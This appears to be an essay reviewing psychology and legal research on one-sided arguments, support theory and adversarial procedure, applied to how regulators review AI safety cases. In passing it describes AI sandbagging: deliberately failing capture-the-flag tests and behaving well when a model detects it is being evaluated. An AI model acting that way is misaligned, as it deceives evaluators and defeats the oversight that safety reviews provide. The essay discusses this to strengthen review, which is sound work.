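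Students who read only the plaintiff's side predicted the votes less accurately than the jurors did, but those who read only the defendant's side were as accurate as the jurors. The signed errors show that even students who read both sides expected too many votes for the plaintiff, who actually got slightly under half. The defendant's arguments therefore moved readers' predictions toward the actual result.

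Something similar could happen with safety cases. If most of the systems that reach a reviewer are safe, documents that push her towards judging them safe may make her more accurate on average. But she would make her mistakes on the few unsafe systems, which reviewers are there to catch.

The size of the bias, measured as the gap between readers of opposite sides, ranged from 0.5 to 5.9 votes across disputes. It tended to be largest when both sides' arguments were strong and about equal, which suggests that one-sided safety cases would do the most damage when a system is borderline. But this pattern is only a hint, because it rests on six disputes.

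A third experiment replaced the written arguments with videos in which actors played the lawyers and spoke for nearly four minutes each. The 203 students predicted an average of 12.6 votes for the plaintiff after seeing the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after seeing the defendant's and 9.9 after seeing both. The gap of 4.9 votes between the first two averages is much larger than the 2.8 in the first experiment, but the choice of disputes and students seems to matter at least as much as the video. The videos covered only the two civil disputes, which already had an average gap of 3.6 votes when the arguments were written. In a fourth experiment, Stanford students read written arguments for the same two disputes, and the gap was 7.1.

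Brenner and his colleagues found the same shift in three experiments, with students from two universities and with both written and spoken arguments, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Its size among people who review AI systems is harder to estimate, because the students had no expertise and nothing at stake, and they were predicting other people's opinions. A regulator's engineer might have weeks to read a safety case and can send questions to the developer. She also knows that the developer wants approval, whereas the students had no reason to trust one side less than the other.

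On the other hand, the students' job was easier in one way, because they could have worked out the missing arguments from the background. A safety case might omit a failed test that nobody outside the company knows about, which a reviewer couldn't discover by thinking harder.

### Asking about the other side

The fourth experiment also tested a remedy. Brenner and colleagues gave 149 Stanford students one side of each of the two civil disputes. Before making their predictions, half of the students rated how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be, on a five-point scale from "much weaker" to "much stronger" than the ones they had just read. The gap between the predictions of readers of opposite sides was 7.1 votes among students who didn't give this rating and 2.7 among those who did.

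On average, the students expected the unseen side to be only slightly weaker than the side they had read. So they seem not to have thought about the other side until somebody asked, rather than to have had a low opinion of it. Most also understood the principle. When asked, 60% said they would have been more confident if they had seen both sides, and only 25% said they would have been less confident.

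This is a large effect for one question, and a regulator could easily add something like it to a review form. But the question gives the reader no information about the dispute. It moves predictions back towards the middle, and might do so equally whether the unseen side is strong or weak. Brenner and his colleagues didn't report whether it made predictions more accurate, so it may not help a reviewer tell sound safety cases from flawed ones.

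Another way to make people consider the other side is to have them argue it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tried this with general-knowledge questions that had two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. People are usually overconfident on such questions. In earlier studies, they were right only about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain.

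In the first experiment, participants answered one set of questions normally. For a second set, they first had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer, and rate the strength of each reason. This made their confidence considerably more realistic. The remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they were at least 90% confident about.

The second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. Participants chose an answer and then wrote down one reason that supported it, one that contradicted it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people already had one in mind. Writing a contrary reason significantly improved calibration. It was also harder, and the researchers excluded 11 people who had written mostly or only supporting reasons when asked for contrary ones.

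Oddly, writing one reason of each kind produced no significant improvement. Koriat and colleagues tested another 44 people to see whether listing the reasons before choosing an answer would help, but it made no difference. They noticed that many of the contrary reasons in this condition only qualified the supporting reason or questioned whether it was true, and that few were independent reasons to prefer the other answer.

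The same thing could easily happen in a safety case. A developer might write "the test problems may not represent real attacks" next to a claim based on those problems. That doubt is legitimate, but it concerns the developer's own argument and gives no separate reason to think the model is dangerous, such as a report of somebody using a similar model in an attack.

In the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of the reasons they had listed for it (a correlation of 0.56), but was practically unrelated to the strength of the reasons they had listed against it. Koriat and his colleagues think that having to write contrary reasons made people less confident overall, but that they still relied on the supporting reasons to decide which answers to be more sure of.

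If reviewers behave the same way, a compulsory list of doubts would make them more pessimistic about every system but do little to help them identify which ones to reject. The participants got slightly more answers right when they wrote contrary reasons, so the exercise may do more than make people pessimistic, but the experiments don't establish how much more.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

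People can consider every weakness in an argument and still be overconfident if they never ask how well the evidence fits a rival explanation. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, used a simulation to estimate how much this omission matters.

McKenzie imagined a judge choosing between two explanations, exactly one of which is true. Let x be the judge's confidence in the first explanation when considering it alone, and y the same for the second. The correct confidence in the first is then x / (x + y). McKenzie's simulated judges instead used x / (x + y)ʷ, where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the second explanation gets. If both explanations seem 80% likely on their own, a judge with w = 1 is 50% confident in the first, while a judge with w = 0 ignores the second and stays at 80%.

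McKenzie ran through 9,801 combinations of x and y, with these average results:

| Weight on the rival explanation (w) | Overconfidence | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 69% |
| 0.5 | 3.7 points | 66% |
| 0 | 11.8 points | 63% |

Judges who ignore the rival explanation are overconfident on average, because the rival tends to be stronger than their confidence implies, although it is sometimes weak enough that ignoring it does no harm to their calibration. As the last column shows, these judges also picked the wrong explanation more often, so making people consider the rival could improve their choices as well as reduce their confidence.

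McKenzie then compared the simulation with data from people who had learned to diagnose two invented illnesses, puneria and zymosis. One group learned to tell them apart. The other learned about each illness separately, by comparing patients who had it with healthy people. Both groups then judged new patients, and McKenzie made sure they understood that each new patient had exactly one of the illnesses.

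When a patient had all four possible symptoms, which fit both illnesses equally well, the first group was about 50% confident in each illness. The second group was about 80% confident in each, although the two figures should add up to 100%. People in the second group had judged how well the symptoms fit the illness they were asked about and ignored the other one.

In a further experiment, McKenzie asked people how confident they were that the patient had puneria, and for some of them added "rather than zymosis" to the question. Among people who had learned about the illnesses separately, the added words reduced overconfidence from 20.9 points to 13.8. The share of correct judgements rose from 56% to 59%, but that difference could have been chance. The added words had no significant effect on people who had learned to tell the illnesses apart, since they were already considering both.

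A question like this fits naturally into the cyber template for frontier AI. A model that can't hack would get a low score on the capture-the-flag challenges, but so would one that is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). A reviewer who asks only whether an incapable model would get this score will say yes, and may become confident for the same reason as the second group of diagnosticians. She would do better to ask how confident she is that the model is incapable rather than sandbagging, and which of the developer's tests could distinguish the two.

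It is less clear that the wording of the top claim would cause the same problem. McKenzie thinks people are less likely to neglect the alternative when it is simply the opposite of the claim. Dark clouds are evidence for rain and, by the same token, evidence against no rain, and most people see this without any help. "Safe" and "unsafe" are opposites in the same way. On this account, the danger lies further down in the argument, where a test result has two or more specific explanations and the safety case mentions only one of them. (How the description of a possibility affects its perceived likelihood is the subject of support theory, which the next section covers.)

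### Weak arguments that backfire

Hearing one side's evidence can make people more confident in the other side. In *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments in which people heard one side of a dispute and then the other. When the second side's case was weak, hearing it often made people more confident in the first side, even though other people had judged that the weak case, on its own, gave some support to the side presenting it. This was more likely when the first case was strong.

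Their explanation is that people expect each side to present a biased selection of its best evidence, and so set a high bar. A case that falls below the bar counts against the side that made it. When a weak case was clearly unbiased, it moved people toward the side it supported.

This is quite close to the reasoning of Grossman and Milgrom's ideal sceptic, who assumes that the best evidence she sees is the best there is. It counts against the view that people just believe whatever is in front of them. But weak evidence can also backfire when there is no advocate to be suspicious of. Brown University (2011) described experiments in which people could take $10 for certain or bet on an event, such as milk in a fridge spoiling by a given date, and win $30 if it happened. People who learned that the fridge had lost power for half an hour were less willing to bet on spoilt milk than people who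 weren't told this. Nobody was trying to persuade them, so suspicion can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps learning about the power cut made people think about one weak cause and forget about the others.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the role of suspicion with a game in which they could measure the strength of the evidence exactly. The participant had to judge whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks revealed one of them. The participant knew that the contestant would win a reward if the participant judged the average to be long (or short, in another version of the game).

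Suppose the contestant who wants her to say "long" reveals a six-inch stick. Taken at face value, the stick is weak evidence that the average is above five inches, but if it is the longest the contestant has, the average is probably well below five.

Before judging, the 723 participants said which stick they expected a contestant to show first. About two-thirds expected the strongest piece of evidence. When these people saw a weak stick, it backfired, and their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third averaged 50.1, so the weak stick had practically no effect on them. Barnett and colleagues didn't control what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the task.

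The game suggests that many people can reason well about selected evidence when the selection is obvious. The participants had just thought about which stick a contestant would show, they knew what the contestant wanted, and they knew that no stick could be longer than nine inches. A reviewer of a safety case has no such known maximum. If a developer reports 40 hours of testing by outside experts, she may not know whether that is close to the best evidence a developer could offer or well short of it. She could find out by asking what the best available evidence for such a claim would look like and comparing it with what the developer supplied.

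These results also complicate the obvious remedy of giving reviewers an opposing document to read alongside the safety case. A weak opposing document could leave them more confident that the system is safe than if they had read none. That added confidence would be reasonable if a capable author had looked hard for problems and found few, but not if the author had only a week and no access to the model.

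## Support theory and how a case describes safety and failure

The students who read one side of a legal dispute were missing half the arguments, but even a reviewer who has all the evidence can misjudge a risk because of how a document words the possibilities. A safety case might describe a model's harmlessness in great detail and sum up the alternative as "unacceptable risk". Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, implies that this difference in detail can affect the reviewer's judgment.

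### Judging a description

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, two of the psychologists who ran the legal-dispute experiments, set out the theory in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of "death due to an accident", which is the same event as death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident. Support theory describes the probabilities people actually give, and it assigns them to descriptions of events, which it calls hypotheses, so two descriptions of the same event can have different probabilities.

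Each hypothesis A has a support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The support may come from hard data or from a vague impression. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

For the judged probability of B, the top of the fraction becomes s(B) and the bottom stays the same. The two fractions add up to one, whatever the supports are. The theory therefore predicts that the judged chances of a patient surviving and of him dying will total 100%, even if different people make the two judgements.

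The other main assumption is about general descriptions. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate it with homicide:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

Replacing a general description of a hypothesis with a list of specific possibilities is called unpacking. It can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws their attention to the ones they remembered. Unpacking a hypothesis should therefore raise its judged probability, and unpacking its rival should lower it. The original theory treated the support for a list as equal to the total support for its items. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this assumption in 1997, because people often give a list less support than the total they give its items when judging them one at a time.

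*Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* (Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai) describes an experiment by Rottenstreich and Tversky in which participants read about a criminal trial. Some judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and others judged the probability that it would end in either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury. These are the same event, but the median answer was higher when the question mentioned the hung jury.

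### Doctors and unnamed diseases

Redelmeier and colleagues tested the theory on doctors, who are closer to professional reviewers than most experimental subjects. They asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half gave probabilities for a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew their answers should add up to 100%.

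With the short list, "none of the above" got an average probability of 50%. With the long list, the possibilities covered by that answer got a total of 69%, and the probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. Any doctor knows that appendicitis causes pain in that spot, so ignorance can't explain the result.

Next, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each doctor judged only one of four possible outcomes, knowing that colleagues were judging the others:

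| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| He dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| He survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| He lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| He lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these must happen, but the averages total 164%. To test whether people exaggerate whatever they are asked about, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students in Toronto about the same man, but gave them only two possibilities. Half judged the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. The researchers concluded that people "overestimate what is specified, not what is under evaluation". If so, describing a system's possible failures vaguely might inflate reviewers' confidence that it is safe, but asking them whether it is safe will not do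 so by itself.

Wording also affected what people decided to do. Another 148 Toronto students read about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four other conditions, such as bleeding around the brain, 32% did. A reviewer's decision to ask for more tests might likewise depend on which dangers a safety case mentions, though she would have far more time and information than the students, who read a single paragraph.

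### "Unsafe" in one piece or in four

Suppose a reviewer's support for "the system is safe" is 9 and her support for "the system is unsafe" is 1. Her judged probability of safety is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%.

Suppose the reviewer gets no new information about the AI system, but someone replaces "unsafe" with four specific routes to harm: a novice uses the model to attack a power grid, a gang uses it to write ransomware, a thief steals the model itself, or the model breaks into a computer system without being told to. If each route has support of 0.8 when she considers it separately, the total is 3.2, and her judged probability of safety falls to 9 / 12.2, or about 74%. If she reads them as a single list, their joint support may be lower than 3.2, in which case her judged probability would be between 74% and 90%.

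These numbers are invented, but a drop of 16 points is plausible, since the doctors' probability for the unnamed diseases moved by 19 points. The theory does not predict which answer is closer to the truth. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking the alternatives to reduce overconfidence. But the doctors in Tel Aviv overestimated the probability of all four outcomes compared with published frequencies, so describing an outcome specifically can also make people overestimate its probability.

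The effect may be largest when a safety case looks strong. Koehler and colleagues asked 115 students and staff at Stanford to judge the chance that various students were majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The only clue was one course each student had taken. The four probabilities should have totalled 100%, but all except seven participants gave higher totals. The totals were highest for courses that fitted all four majors well, such as statistics.

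The researchers explain this by supposing that strong evidence for one possibility makes people think less carefully about each of the others. In their model, the support for "not A" is the combined support of A's specific rivals, multiplied by a weight of 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant. The higher the support for A, the more its rivals lose. (In the invented example, the weight was 1 / 3.2, or about 0.31.)

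Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, illustrate the idea with an election. People judging a popular incumbent's chances may look for reasons he could lose, such as a dubious business deal, while people judging an obscure challenger's chances are more likely to think about each of the rivals who could win. Similarly, a reviewer reading an impressive safety case may look for flaws in the argument without thinking through specific ways the system could do harm. Koriat and colleagues saw something similar when people who were asked to give contrary reasons merely qualified the supporting ones.

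### Every route blocked, or some route open

Support theory's unpacking rule applies to alternatives joined by "or", such as homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger. A claim of safety usually joins its parts with "and", because every route to harm must be blocked. The theory gives no reason to expect that listing parts that must all be true will make safety seem more likely. It would therefore be a misapplication of the theory to conclude that a safety case makes reviewers overconfident because it unpacks safety into dozens of parts and leaves failure in one piece.

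The opposite claim, that the system is unsafe, joins its parts with "or". The system is unsafe if a novice can use it to attack a power grid, or a gang can use it to write ransomware, and so on. When a developer splits the top claim of the cyber template into claims about particular attackers, methods and targets, it has to name each danger to deny it. The developer may therefore be unpacking failure, which would make the reviewer more worried.

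Whether naming the dangers reassures the reviewer depends on the evidence that accompanies each denial. In the invented example, the four routes had support of 0.8 each before she saw any evidence against them. If the developer's evidence cuts each one to 0.5, their total is 2 and she is 82% sure that the system is safe, down from the 90% she started with. If it cuts each to 0.25, she returns to 90%, and if it cuts each to 0.1, she reaches about 96%. Naming the dangers therefore reassures her only if the evidence removes more than about two-thirds of the routes' initial support. Support theory can't predict whether it will, because the theory takes the supports as given and doesn't explain how a test result changes them.

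Some descriptions of safety do use "or". A developer might write that a model will cause no harm because it lacks the ability, or because safeguards would stop it, or because it would choose not to. Goemans and colleagues call these arguments from inability, control and trustworthiness. Support theory predicts that such a list will make safety seem more likely than simply calling the model safe would. Developers may come to rely on these lists when they can no longer claim inability for their strongest models.

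### Branches that nobody drew

If a document leaves out a danger, a reviewer can react to it only if she thinks of it herself. Psychologists tested how well people do this long before support theory existed. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams that sorted the things that can go wrong into branches. One diagram covered the reasons a car might fail to start. Participants estimated how often the cause would lie in each branch, including a final branch for "all other problems".

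Some participants saw a diagram with several branches removed. They should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems". For example, if people with the full diagram gave 40% to those branches and 8% to "all other problems", people with the shortened diagram should have given "all other problems" 48%. The participants moved far too little. Car mechanics made the same mistake, even though they knew the subject well.

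Leveson argues that a reviewer who checks what is in a safety case will not notice a hazard that nobody listed. Much of her evidence concerned the people who write safety cases, but the fault-tree experiments, which concern readers, support her argument. The cyber template's version of "all other problems" is the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks", a single claim that has to cover every kind of attack nobody has thought of.

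However, the experiments are evidence against trusting incomplete lists, whichever side writes them. The diagrams listed failures rather than arguing that cars are reliable, and people still underestimated what was missing. A critic who left an important danger out of a document about a model's dangers would probably mislead readers in the same way.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two, as support theory would later predict. But adding detail to the diagram had only small effects. A developer could therefore write pages about one kind of attack without making it seem much more important, and a reviewer may pay more attention to the number of branches than to the detail in each.

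One possible remedy is to ask reviewers what they don't know. In the first study in *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 134 students answered trivia questions and gave reasons for their confidence. They were 67% confident on average and got 62% of the answers right. Those who thought more about missing information were less overconfident.

In two further experiments, Walters and colleagues asked some participants to list unknowns before they stated their confidence. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and more effectively than asking for reasons to prefer another answer. It lowered confidence on topics where people had been overconfident, but not where they had been well calibrated or underconfident, which is better than lowering confidence equally on every topic. But the researchers did not expect listing unknowns to change people's answers, so it may correct a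 reviewer's confidence without helping her spot a flawed case. A reviewer would also have to know enough to name the relevant unknowns, such as how many tests the developer ran and didn't report.

### Lists that make a risk look smaller

Naming dangers can also reassure people, especially if each danger comes with a small number. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, told participants that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read about a single kind of flea. Another read about seven kinds that could carry the infection, and another read about the same seven with a probability for each, such as 8%. The seven probabilities added up to 58%. All 376 participants whose answers counted then rated how likely people were to catch the infection, on a slider that ran from 0 to 100 but showed no numbers:

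| What participants read, besides the 58% total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One kind of flea | 56 |
| Seven kinds of flea | 61 |
| Seven kinds of flea, each with its probability | 48 |

The plain list raised the perceived risk, as support theory predicts, but including the probabilities more than reversed the effect. In another experiment, some participants read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. Others read that it also caused headaches in a further 0.001% through a second protein. The second group thought a headache was less likely, although the stated risk was slightly higher. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that small probabilities make people think about why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these impressions in a way closer to averaging than adding.

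A quantified safety case could easily produce this effect. In the earlier illustration, a risk becomes unacceptable at one in ten million per year. If a developer lists 20 separate routes to the same disaster and puts each at one in 200 million, each risk is a twentieth of the threshold, but together they reach it. A reviewer who adds up the figures will notice. The participants were rating how likely the infection felt, not calculating, so the effect is probably a bigger danger for a board skimming a summary than for an engineer checking the sums.

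Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples had no effect on judged probability and that listing atypical ones lowered it. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from "a disease". Support theory as it stood could not explain this. Sloman and colleagues' explanation is that people consider the listed examples instead of the ones they would have thought of themselves, such as cancer, while the theory assumes they consider both.

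This seems to contradict the results from the Stanford doctors, whose extra diagnoses included a very typical one. One difference is that the doctors gave each diagnosis its own number, while Sloman and colleagues' participants judged a whole phrase at once. Unpacking may work more reliably when people judge each item separately. But other experiments found an effect from merely mentioning the items, as with the seven fleas and the hung jury, so the matter isn't settled.

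Hadjichristidis and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,115 participants to test whether more varied examples raise the judged probability of an event. Some people judged the chance that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month. Others saw Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki as the examples. The more varied examples led to higher judged probabilities overall. In a pilot study with 86 people, descriptions without examples received probabilities between those for similar and varied examples, so listing very similar examples may lower the judged probability compared with listing none.

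None of these experiments used safety cases. If the findings carry over, they suggest the following effects for wordings that a developer could plausibly use about cyberattacks:

| Wording | How risky the system would seem | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Unacceptable cyber risk", with no routes named | Less risky than if reviewers rated each route separately | Redelmeier and colleagues |
| "Ransomware, sabotage of a power grid or theft of a model" | Probably riskier than with no list | Karmarkar and Kupor |
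| The same three routes, each with a small probability | Less risky than with only the total | Karmarkar and Kupor |
| An attack through a smart fridge "or any other attack" | Less risky than "an attack" | Sloman and colleagues |
| Three kinds of phishing email "or any other attack" | Less risky than with three unrelated kinds of attack | Hadjichristidis and colleagues |
| A list that leaves out a major route | Less risky than it should | Fischhoff and colleagues |

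Most of the wordings in the table are reassuring, partly because of which ones it includes. An author who wanted to alarm people could describe varied, vivid routes to failure and leave out the numbers. The one-sided form of a safety case does not determine which wording its author will use, but a developer that wants approval has an incentive to find the reassuring ones, and could do so by trial and error without knowing any psychology.

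### When safe and unsafe don't add up to 100%

The theory's rule for two possibilities also has exceptions. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found conditions in which the judgements total less than 100%. Some people judged the chance that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the chance of the reverse. Most people know little about either freezing point, and both groups gave low answers. By contrast, those of McKenzie's diagnosticians who had learned about two illnesses separately gave each a chance of about 80%, for a total well over 100%.

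*The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity of Perceived Certainty* (Windschitl, 2000) argues that even when people's probabilities for two complementary possibilities add up to 100%, how certain they feel about one may not mirror how certain they feel about the other. Someone who has to choose a number between 0 and 100 is in effect dividing 100 points between the two possibilities, which reminds her to consider the second. Someone who simply feels fairly certain of something gets no such reminder. The scale itself might therefore produce the totals that support theory predicts.

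This is relevant to AI because companies and boards often describe risks in words, as Anthropic does with its ratings of "very low" and "low". If Windschitl is right, a reviewer who approves a system because the risk seems "low" may have given less thought to the alternative than one who had to write down a percentage. Asking for a number would be an easy precaution, though the reviewer would still have to work out what the number should be.

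### Seven steps at 95%

The "and" in a safety claim is also why doubts accumulated so quickly in the fragment of the cyber template that Barrett and colleagues examined. The fragment's claim was that detecting a new type of AI-enabled attack and taking the model offline would take no more than seven days. It had three subclaims, each with a piece of evidence and a side-claim that the evidence was good enough. One more side-claim, that the three subclaims were sufficient, brought the number of components to seven.

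Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in two ways. The product method multiplies the confidence figures for the seven components, which assumes that the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Under either method, each component needs 99.3% confidence for the conclusion to reach 95%. With lower figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, the product method gave a confidence of 20%. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

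They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the sum of doubts doesn't require it. The chance that at least one component fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, however they are related. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of seven steps should therefore be at least 65% confident that all seven hold, which is slightly below the figure for independent steps. Her confidence could be as high as 95% if the steps all hold or all fail together. Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to reach 99.3% confidence in any of the claims in their example, which was only a small fragment of a full safety case.

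Nobody has tested how reviewers combine their confidence in the steps of a safety case. If they do something like averaging, as Karmarkar and Kupor suspect people do with small risks, seven steps at 95% will leave them about 95% sure of the conclusion. They would then be overconfident even if they had judged every step correctly. Unlike the effects of unpacking, this error would favour the developer whenever the safety claim depends on many steps, because averaging ignores how doubt accumulates from one step to the next.

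A developer can reduce the problem by supporting the same claim with several separate arguments, as Barrett and colleagues suggest. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 4% chance that both fail. But the second argument adds much less if the two share a weakness. For example, a model that can tell when it is being tested could deliberately fail the hacking challenges and also behave well in the tests of its trustworthiness.

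## What courts do about one-sided presentation

The idea of giving a decision-maker two opposing arguments comes from the courts. In an adversarial procedure, which is common in English-speaking countries, each party gathers its own evidence and presents it to a judge or jury who mostly listen. Continental European countries more often use an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge or another official investigates. Real legal systems mix the two, as *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) points out. A regulator who reads only the developer's safety case is using neither procedure, because she leaves the investigating to others, as an adversarial judge does, but hears from only one party.

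In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), the legal scholar Mirjan Damaska compared how the two procedures handle witnesses. In a continental trial, the witness tells the judge what he knows in his own words. The judge then questions him, and the parties can add a few questions at the end. To ask sensible questions, the judge must first read a file summarising what the witnesses are likely to say. In an adversarial trial, each party calls its own witnesses, often after rehearsing their testimony, and the other party cross-examines them. The judge knows very little about the case in advance.

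Both arrangements can mislead the judge. The continental judge forms a theory while reading the file, and may then be more receptive to testimony that fits it. The adversarial judge can keep an open mind for longer, but may never hear a fact that neither party wants to mention. A rehearsed witness may also fill gaps in his memory with whatever the lawyer seems to expect. A regulator who investigated an AI system herself could, like the continental judge, come to favor evidence that fits her early theory, especially if she began by reading the developer's safety case.

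### Two voices or one

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind began testing these procedures in the laboratory. Their first experiment, published in 1972, examined the legal theorist Lon Fuller's claim that adversarial presentation stops judges from making up their minds too early.

In an experiment, college students acting as judges decided whether a man who had responded violently to an assault in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. They heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 suggesting he had and 25 suggesting he hadn't. For half of the students, one person read out all 50. The others heard a prosecutor read the damaging statements and a defence lawyer read the favourable ones. Beforehand, the researchers had given some of the students similar cases, in most of which the violence was unlawful, so that they would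 expect this defendant to be guilty too.

Students who expected guilt convicted more often when they heard one presenter instead of two, while the other students reached much the same verdicts either way. The difference was largest partway through, when the students had heard only the statements against the defendant. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the research in 1977, suggest that people discount what an advocate tells them because they expect bias, and are less critical of a presenter who seems neutral.

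Damaska objects that the students took every statement as true and only had to decide what followed from it, which is more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence. He also objects that the case had no correct answer. Students who stuck to their expectation of guilt might have been right, so the experiment can't show which procedure is more accurate.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about safety cases, because every student heard both sides and only the number of presenters differed. It suggests that a reviewer who already expects a system to be safe might do better with two opposing documents than with one balanced report. It doesn't test what happens when the reviewer gets only the favourable half, although the largest difference appeared when the students had heard one half of the facts.

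### What advocates do to the evidence

The next experiment was about the lawyers. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to investigate a similar fight. The students bought facts from the experimenter with points that they thought would affect their pay, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

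Half of the students were partisans, who would earn more if their client won. The other half were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured his side.

Defenders of the adversarial system had claimed that partisans investigate more thoroughly. In the experiment, partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when just 25% of the facts favoured their client (about 26 on average, compared with about 20). Partisans then passed on few facts that hurt their client. Those who had found 25% favourable facts gave the judge a selection that was, on average, between 86% and 96% favourable by the researchers' index of bias.

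A judge who heard only one partisan would therefore have a hopelessly distorted picture. Lind and colleagues combined the selections of pairs of students to see what a judge would receive from both lawyers:

| Share of discovered facts favouring party A | Share reaching the judge from two neutral lawyers | From A's partisan and a neutral lawyer | From two opposing partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
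| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

(For two neutral lawyers or two partisans, the last row is simply the first seen from the other side.)

The middle arrangement is the closest to a developer's safety case accompanied by a neutral evaluator's report. It works much better than one partisan alone, but the developer's side still gets more than its share in every row. Adding an opposing partisan removes this advantage when the evidence is balanced. When the evidence is lopsided, the losing side searches harder, so two partisans make the evidence look more balanced than it is. For example, if the evidence is three to one against a party, the judge sees a ratio of less than two to one.

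The adversarial approach has a drawback, often called false balance. Suppose nearly all the evidence suggests a model is harmless. A determined critic could still collect enough odd results to make the question look fairly open, and a determined developer could do the same for an obviously dangerous model. Lind and colleagues point out that the extra searching is useful if the first facts found are unrepresentative, but hides the strength of the better case if they are representative.

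Advocates can also exaggerate what the evidence means. *Adversarial Decision Making* models a court in which each party offers its own interpretation of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but gains the party more if it does. The court's decisions end up favouring the party whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely to be true. This bias disappears as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits the evidence, so it should be worst for reviewers who can't follow the technical dispute.

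The partisan students in Lind and colleagues' experiment passed on slightly more of the unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan than when they faced a neutral lawyer. The researchers thought that these students were so keen to win that they misread some bad facts as good ones. Diamond and Zeisel suggest instead that the students expected the other side to reveal the bad facts anyway and preferred to mention them first. Defence lawyers do this when they ask a client about his criminal record before the prosecutor can. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, the prospect of a critic could make a safety case more candid.

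They are less convinced by the finding about diligence, because each student had only one case, while a real lawyer with a weak case can settle it and spend the time on a better one. They also think the researchers compared the adversarial procedure with a caricature of the European one, in which lawyers in fact play a large part. So the experiments don't establish which country's courts are better, but they show how partisans and neutral investigators can shape a body of evidence.

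Students in the United States, England, France and Germany preferred the adversarial procedure when Thibaut and Walker gave them a choice of procedures. Their preference is relevant to whether developers and the public would accept a review as fair, but people can prefer a procedure that makes more mistakes.

### Finding what one side is hiding

In experiments published in 2000, Michael Block and colleagues gave the party who deserved to lose a secret that would damage its own case. None of the lawyers in the experiments described above had a secret that would lose them the case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and a referee only listened. In the inquisitorial version, the referee asked the questions.

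When only the guilty party knew about the damaging fact, the inquisitorial version exposed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the other party had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better. An opponent with a clue knows what to ask and has more reason than a referee to keep asking.

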